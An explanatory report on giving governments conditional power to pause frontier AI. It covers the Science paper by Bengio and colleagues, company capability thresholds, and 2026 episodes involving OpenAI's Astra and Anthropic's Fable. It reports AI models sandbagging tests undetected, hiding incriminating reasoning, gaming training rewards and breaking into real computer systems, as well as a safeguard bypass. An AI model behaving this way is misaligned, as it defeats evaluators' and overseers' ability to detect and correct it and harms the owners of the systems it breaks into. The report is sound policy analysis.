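# Government power to pause frontier AI development when dangerous capabilities appear

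## What the Science paper proposed and why the pause is conditional

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, some AI researchers have argued that governments need the power to stop companies from building or offering such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and to maintain the pause until adequate protections exist. This pause is conditional because it begins only after a stated finding or event, called the trigger, and ends when stated protections are in place.

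In this debate, development means training and improving a model, including the company's own use of it before release, and deployment means making the model available to users outside the company. A company can therefore develop a model, discover that it is very good at breaking into computer systems, and keep using it internally without deploying it. A dangerous capability is an ability, like this one, that could cause severe harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) includes dangerous capabilities in its definition of a frontier model and explains that such models are hard to regulate because these capabilities can arise unexpectedly, people can misuse a model once it is deployed, and the capabilities are hard to keep from spreading.

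### The paper and its case

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked governments to acquire the power to pause frontier AI development. *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They also include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the economics Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication. Four work at Chinese universities. All 25 listed affiliations with universities or research institutes, though Jeff Clune also advised Google DeepMind and Anca Dragan joined that company after the group had written the manuscript.

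The *Science* paper argued that capabilities were growing much faster than safety research or government oversight. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective annually and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient, so a fixed budget bought about 3.5 times as much effective training as the year before. Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Government rules often relied on voluntary compliance and left out military systems and systems still in research. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

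Most of the remedies in the paper do not involve halting AI development. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers, legal liability, and safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that risk stays within set limits. They reserved the power to halt development for cases where these measures fall short.

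### Five powers, and the conditions on them

The key sentence covers only "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could circumvent human control. For these, governments must be prepared to do five things:

- license development, so that a company needs permission before it builds such a system;
- restrict the system's autonomy in key societal roles, which limits what it may do without a human decision;
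- halt development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities";
- mandate access controls, meaning limits on who may use a model and for what;
- require information security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

Only the halt depends on "worrying capabilities". Licensing has to come earlier, before anyone knows what the finished system can do. The closing phrase, "until adequate protections are ready", most naturally applies to all five powers, which would make them all temporary.

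The powers also depend on one another. With licensing, a government would know which developers to order to stop. Security matters because a halt achieves little if somebody else already has a stolen copy of the model. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that governments "must be prepared to" use these powers, they were asking for readiness, not for any government to halt anything at that time.

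### What changed from the 2023 preprint

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had already asked for most of this in a preprint of 24 October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The *Science* version went further in several places.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 25 (Trevor Darrell joined) |
| Power to stop | "pause development" | "halt their development and deployment" |
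| Limits on autonomy in key societal roles | Absent | Included |
| Timing of preparation | Governments "must be prepared" | The same, plus "build these capacities now" |
| Link to capabilities | Safety standards that depend on what a model can do | Requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows |

Adding deployment closed a gap in the power to pause development. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers often discover capabilities only after release, and a power over development alone would not let a government withdraw a model that the public is already using. Limiting the power to deployment would leave out dangerous systems that companies run in-house.

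Automatic requirements are settled before a crisis, so the government doesn't have to decide on them while a company with billions of dollars at stake is arguing that its model is fine. It is unclear whether the halt itself was meant to be automatic. The paper describes the automatic measures only as "strict requirements", and a government that must "be prepared to" halt development would presumably still have to decide whether to do so.

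These proposals were not very original, and the authors did not claim they were. TIME reported in October 2023 that the preprint's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. BetaKit reported in *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023) that the preprint's policy supplement also recommended giving regulators the power to audit AI systems and pause their development.

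### Why a condition instead of a date

An open letter in March 2023 made a rival proposal, asking AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Russell. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, repeated the call in *Policymaking In The Pause*, a brief for policymakers that asked for a pause until the companies had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

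That end point is close to the one in *Science*. But the letter called on companies to stop immediately, whatever their models could do, while Bengio and colleagues addressed governments and made the stop depend on evidence.

The pause is conditional because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, people disagree about it, and a policy that requires everyone to accept the same forecast will never pass. People can support an if-then rule without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who thinks such capabilities are decades away should expect the rule to stay inactive and impose little burden, and someone who expects them within two years gets a pause when it is needed.

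Institutions take years to build, while dangerous capabilities can appear suddenly, so a government that waits for evidence before creating the power to pause development will have it too late. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. Suppose C is the cost of building the capacity, p is the chance that a dangerous capability appears before governments would otherwise be ready, and L is the harm that a timely halt would avoid. Preparing is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. If L is catastrophic, a p of a few per cent may be enough. Bengio and colleagues give no figures for these quantities, but their reasoning is the same as for buying insurance, and it is hard to fault if C is modest.

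The Science paper's argument justifies giving governments the power to pause development, but it gives much less guidance on using that power. Halting development would delay AI's benefits and let rivals gain ground, and if the alarm were false, those losses would not make anyone safer. The paper does not weigh these losses against the risks a halt would reduce.

Finally, the closest scrutiny would apply only to the few most powerful systems, which companies train on billion-dollar supercomputers. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

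Some people who would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause also backed conditional pauses in 2023. They thought a much wider coalition would accept a conditional pause, and that agreeing on some conditions would leave room to add others later. They also worried about a hasty pause. A ban in a few countries could send researchers elsewhere. A ban on large training runs that didn't cover chips and algorithms could let potential progress accumulate, leading to a sudden advance and a fiercer race when the ban ended. This last worry applies equally to a badly designed conditional pause, because a trigger determines when a pause begins but doesn't close gaps in what it covers.

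### Is a condition enough?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept the case for preparation but doubt that the stop can be brief. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course. They mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". For this they want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They stress that building it does not commit anyone to using it, and that people who reject their view of the risks could still support it. Bengio and colleagues make the same appeal to people who disagree.

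Barnett and Scher, by contrast, expect that the world will need a global halt, which they divide into an emergency response to any immediate danger, a short pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last decades. They would rather halt before AI reaches dangerous levels than after. Their reason is also the most serious objection to waiting for a trigger. The decision has to anticipate danger, because "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses." They add that AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before progress must stop. If so, a conditional pause becomes harder to impose the longer its condition takes to be met. They do not claim to know the right moment to halt, and their list of roughly 400 research questions includes when to press the switch, who should control it, and how many false alarms to tolerate.

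The argument continued in December 2026, now between people who all expected very powerful AI soon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei cites the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

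Amodei's position is also a conditional pause of a sort, but with the burden of proof reversed. Anthropic would continue until it came to believe that safety was out of reach, whereas Bengio and colleagues want developers to show that risk is within acceptable limits and governments to be able to enforce a stop.

Support for preparing first has spread inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wrote that the world lacked such tools. *Science* had published the advice to build these capacities immediately two years earlier.

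Criticism from the other direction concerns how much priority to give to slowing AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change limits its effects on society more than capability does. They want institutional reform and a broad set of defences centred on societal resilience. They fault some of the industry's strongest critics for treating slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe, yet they grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Their position is therefore compatible with a pause power as one measure among several.

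They disagree with Bengio and colleagues on a question of fact. Bengio and colleagues also want research into resilience, but predict that AI systems will eventually get around the defences humans build. If that prediction is right, resilience is also a temporary measure, and another safeguard is needed for when it fails. The point about slow organisations is strongest for harms caused by widespread adoption, such as job disruption, and is less reassuring about a capability that a single attacker could use.

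### Reception

In the University of Oxford release, Russell described the paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto came closest to discussing a halt when she said that countries must agree to restrict the development and use of AI and share information to monitor compliance. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg stressed that he favoured more AI research, directed at safety.

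One signatory's comments about tone offer some evidence that the milder formula drew in people whom the earlier letters had not. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded a robotics company, signed the preprint after declining to sign those letters, and told TIME that its cautiously optimistic tone suited him better. In an online forum, a co-author called the preprint the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do "aside from pausing AI", which suggests that at least one of the group did not see it as a call for a pause.

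Early critics focused more on licensing than on the halt. Some developers and commentators warned that licences would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this "completely false" because only developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He said the real danger was that companies would weaken the law as legislators wrote it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, VentureBeat reported in 2023. That objection is weaker against a conditional power than against an immediate moratorium, because the power is for future systems and LeCun's view implies it would go unused for a long time.

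The paper by Bengio and colleagues has at least 232 citations in the Scopus database. Tsinghua University, where three of the authors work, has published a full Chinese translation.

### What the proposal leaves open

The four-page *Science* paper mentions the halt in part of one sentence, and Bengio and colleagues do not define "worrying capabilities". Elsewhere they list abilities that auditors should look for, including self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible, but they do not specify what level of any ability would be worrying. Existing models can already do some hacking, so the list cannot serve as a threshold by itself.

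"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" names no authority beyond "governments" and fast-acting expert institutions. It does not specify what notice a company would receive, whether the company could appeal, or whether a halt would cover one model, one company or all frontier development. It also gives no test for restarting. It places the burden of proof on developers, which implies that a company would have to show its protections were adequate, but it sets no standard for adequacy.

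A legislature could borrow much of the procedure from how governments regulate medicines or aircraft. Setting the missing threshold is harder. The conditional argument depends most on that threshold, because people who disagree about the future can share an if-then rule only while they agree on whether its condition has been met.

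## The trigger: which capabilities would justify a pause, and who decides

Bengio and colleagues want auditors to look for five capabilities: self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Each needs a threshold before it can serve as a trigger for a pause.

### From a list to a threshold

Companies have written the most detailed thresholds so far. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical level if it brings a new kind of danger. For hacking, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan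 and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four thresholds, and they cover different ground.

| Capability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold |
| Making pathogens accessible | High and Critical thresholds | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
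| Other weapons | Chemical weapons as above; nuclear under study | Chemical weapons as above; automated weapons research named, but tests cover only AI research for now |
| Self-replication | Under study | No threshold |
| Large-scale persuasion | Left to other company policies | No threshold |
| Not on the *Science* list | Automated AI research | Automated AI research; sabotage by models in high-stakes settings |

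OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because the company tracks only severe harms that also meet four other criteria. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic used self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards until October 2024, when it decided that the level of capability it had chosen did not warrant them.

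Even when the companies worry about the same capability, they set different thresholds for it. OpenAI counts automated AI research as Critical if, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. On speed alone, if AI tools tripled the rate of progress, they would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

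### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

Tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that breaks into a hardened browser in a laboratory has shown it can do so, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests may well show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements.

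Developers can narrow the gap between what tests show and what a model can do. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a request, at their most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. It still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model could do in the world.

A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without detection when told to do so. The setting was artificial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But it also found that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal anything incriminating there, so testers who rely on that reasoning to catch deliberate failure have less evidence.

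Tests of what a model is inclined to do have limits too. In 2026 Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment of that severity. A trigger based only on capability would not cover this kind of problem.

### How early a pause has to start

Because tests can miss things, Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins. An invented example shows how large. Suppose that a model can cause severe harm once its true score on some scale reaches 60, and that tests may understate its ability by up to 15 points. The developer tests every three months, and ability grows by 5 points a month in between. To be sure of stopping in time, the developer has to subtract both the possible error and the possible growth:

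60 − 15 − (3 × 5) = 30

A model that scores 30 may really be at 45, and by the next test it may have reached 60, the dangerous level. The pause must therefore start at a measured score of 30. Cutting the test error from 15 points to 5 raises the trigger to 40, as does keeping the less accurate test but running it every month. Doing both raises it to 50.

A low trigger causes false alarms. Suppose five models score 32, 36, 44, 51 and 58, these scores happen to be accurate, and none of the models would have improved further. None is dangerous. A trigger at 30 stops all five, and a trigger at 40 stops three. A trigger at 60 stops none, but a model that scored 59 could really be at 74. Only better or more frequent tests can reduce false alarms without adding risk.

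Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set fixed numbers of this sort, with a sixfold buffer and a three-month testing cycle. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed buffer and allowed up to six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, unless a large increase in effective training compute came sooner. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had led teams to test often but less thoroughly, and that the science was too immature to set a precise buffer.

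Both reasons are plausible, but in the invented example a six-month gap lowers the trigger to 15, and even a perfect test only brings it back to 30. Uncertainty about the right buffer is also a poor reason for having no number, since more uncertainty calls for a bigger buffer.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers because tests are weak. Developers would make a safety case, as companies already do in aviation and medical devices. In it, they would identify the hazards, describe the protections against them, model the possible outcomes and show that the system will not cross certain red lines. Their claims would all be specific enough for evidence to refute.

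The government would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors to check each case, run its own tests, and hold developers liable if their claims later proved false. An ambiguous result would count against the developer. In the invented example, a company whose model scored 35 could avoid a pause by producing evidence that the true score was well below 50. Developers of weak models could easily show that their models are safe, because those models can't do much.

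Strong safeguards can lower a model's risk without reducing its capabilities, so a risk threshold could allow a very capable, well-guarded model that a capability threshold would stop. Because safety cases assess risk, they are more flexible than a simple capability threshold and give developers more room to argue against a pause.

The weak point is whoever judges the developer's evidence. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to test frontier models reliably, which is one reason they want developers to do the work. But a government that cannot run the tests may also struggle to find flaws in a long technical argument that a company wrote to win approval. Outside auditors help only if they have enough access and do not depend on the developer for income.

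### Pausing together

Most of the conditional pause appeared in a scheme for the whole industry before the *Science* paper. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2023, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
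3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the company itself or through an auditor, and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and puts protections in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets set safety thresholds.

In the scheme's distinctive third step, other developers pause too. A company that pauses alone loses its lead to rivals, who may be a few months from the same capability. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one in which the law requires both the tests and the pause. They consider it promising but see obstacles, above all antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

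Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme does not define "sufficiently dangerous". The threshold should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but it must also be low enough to catch every dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett call the balance an open question.

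### What companies promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. This amounts to a promise to pause under certain conditions, but the companies choose the thresholds and the commitments are voluntary.

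The frameworks that followed were mostly vague about when to pause development. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, and they scored from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company specified the capability level that would make it pause.

OpenAI is more definite than most. If a model reaches Critical, the company commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, "specified" means the halt could end when OpenAI finishes writing the standard, although a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the company does not state how sure it must be that safeguards work.

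Anthropic has moved away from a fixed trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. It replaced that promise in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

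Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
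- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments applies in a close race with a careless rival, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet this is when many people would most want a pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

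Anthropic defends this by arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument against binding only one company, but it does not apply to a rule that binds all developers, which Anthropic supports.

### The Astra case

The first real test of OpenAI's Critical threshold came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI let internal activities involving Astra continue only if they met stricter security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access, and paused the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)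 reported that OpenAI had told the White House voluntarily, and that it might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

OpenAI had separately stopped some training after its models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of Astra workloads.

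OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new controls used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The controls also included a small conditional pause. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for whole models.

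OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In the same post, the company judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

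The delay produced measurable improvements. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated environment with tempting but forbidden targets, Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and six days after release it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

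The wording of OpenAI's promise leaves it unclear whether the company kept it. OpenAI acted because it could not rule the capability out, without waiting for certainty, which is how a trigger with a safety margin should work. But it had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it continued any work that met controls it was still introducing. OpenAI could fairly reply that on 7 August it had only a suspicion, and that the new controls were the safeguards.

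The rules were also unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical threshold, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (18 August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it while models were approaching or reaching those thresholds.

### Anthropic's earlier delays

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes two occasions earlier that year when the company slowed some of its own work without announcing it at the time.

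In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in its training. For example, it addressed notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and piled on caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

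In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

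Bad behaviour and faulty equipment caused the two delays, and OpenAI's two-week stop followed an accident. A government trigger tied only to dangerous capabilities would have missed all three. This is a good reason to let certain events start a pause as well, including a serious security breach or signs that a model is gaming its training.

### Companies as judges of their own triggers

A developer has advantages as the judge. It sees test results first, knows its systems best, and can act quickly. OpenAI announced restrictions within a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra, and a regulator would probably need staff already inside the company to act that fast. The 2026 cases also suggest that companies will sometimes slow down without being forced to.

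Still, in each case the company decided what counted as a problem, how much work to stop and when to resume. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

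This arrangement makes the companies' conclusions hard to compare. A week after the Astra warning, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but they had written different thresholds, and Anthropic's include none for hacking.

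A company also cannot act on incidents it fails to notice. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest Claude break-in occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found it through a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Outsiders learned of the February and April delays only at the end of August, too late to question how Anthropic had handled them.

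Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge whether those arguments are adequate. Bengio and colleagues want governments to play much the same role. For that to work, someone outside the company needs the legal authority to reject a safety case and stop development.

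## The legal power: what governments can order today

None of the main AI laws gives a government the power to pause development. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty instruments that govern AI, from statutes in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam to technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and all seven concern a running system, a service or a product on the market. The instruments that deal with a decision to develop a model, such as OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments, are voluntary.

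Six of the seven laws let a public authority order a stop. The exception is California's AI Transparency Act, which is mainly about labelling. It requires a provider to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer removes the function that marks content as AI-made.

| Law | Who can order a stop | On what ground | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Sale or supply of a general-purpose model in the EU |
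| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Several regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Several regulators | The provider refuses to make corrections | The service |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system or service |
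| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | State management agencies | A serious incident | The system |

### Europe and Asia

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. The Commission can use it to require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

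The Commission's power covers only the EU market because the AI Act regulates products. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could therefore take a model off sale in Europe while the company kept training it and selling it elsewhere. It has had this power only since 2 August 2026, and it is still unclear how readily the Commission would use it.

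The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

Government powers in Asia depend even less on what a model can do. China's rules are meant to control information, and regulators usually suspend a service only after its provider has refused to correct a problem. South Korea's emergency power can be used on one ground that doesn't depend on the company's assessment, but any of dozens of officials could use it, and the recipient of an order may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency. He considers Vietnam's law the most complete national one because it gives duties to developers and providers as well as powers to the state. Officials must still wait for a serious incident before they can suspend a system,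 except under a transitional rule for older systems that they judge likely to cause serious harm.

### An order that created no licence

*Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told US officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The section on this scheme does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

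The president had little power to go further alone. Just Security noted that a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing legal power, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

State laws do not fill those gaps. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports the power to stop a model.

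The order did, however, leave intact whatever powers federal agencies already had. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

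The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone.

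This was formally an access control, one of the five powers that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but it halted deployment worldwide because the company could not separate the people it had to exclude from everyone else. It did not halt development. Losing foreign employees' access may have slowed some work, but other staff could continue, and Anthropic trained a new safeguard during the suspension.

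The legal basis was weak. Commerce had imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic through a procedure that lets officials do this to a single company by confidential letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, noted that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country.

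It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers. But under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct the original code from it. A legal technology company sued over the directive on 23 June.

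The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

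If those results are right, the report showed a flaw in Fable's safeguards but no new danger to the public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published nothing to contradict it. The company also argued that applying a similar standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since nobody knows how to build a safeguard that no user can get around.

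Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It blocked over 99 per cent of attempts, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

The episode resembled a conditional pause, with a finding, a stop, a new protection and a restart. But the government never published a standard for stopping or restarting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier removed a real danger or only gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

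### Approval without a licence

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting permanent. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

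This time the government issued no order, but OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market, and refusing would have been risky. When Fable returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both called the result a de facto licensing regime, despite the two groups' different politics. Adam Conner, who wrote the second paper, added that the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

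That description fits the companies' behaviour, since both waited for approval. But in a normal licensing system, applicants know what they have to prove. In the legal publication Lawfare in October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) observed that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether companies in it could share models with other governments.

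### Bills that would create a power to stop

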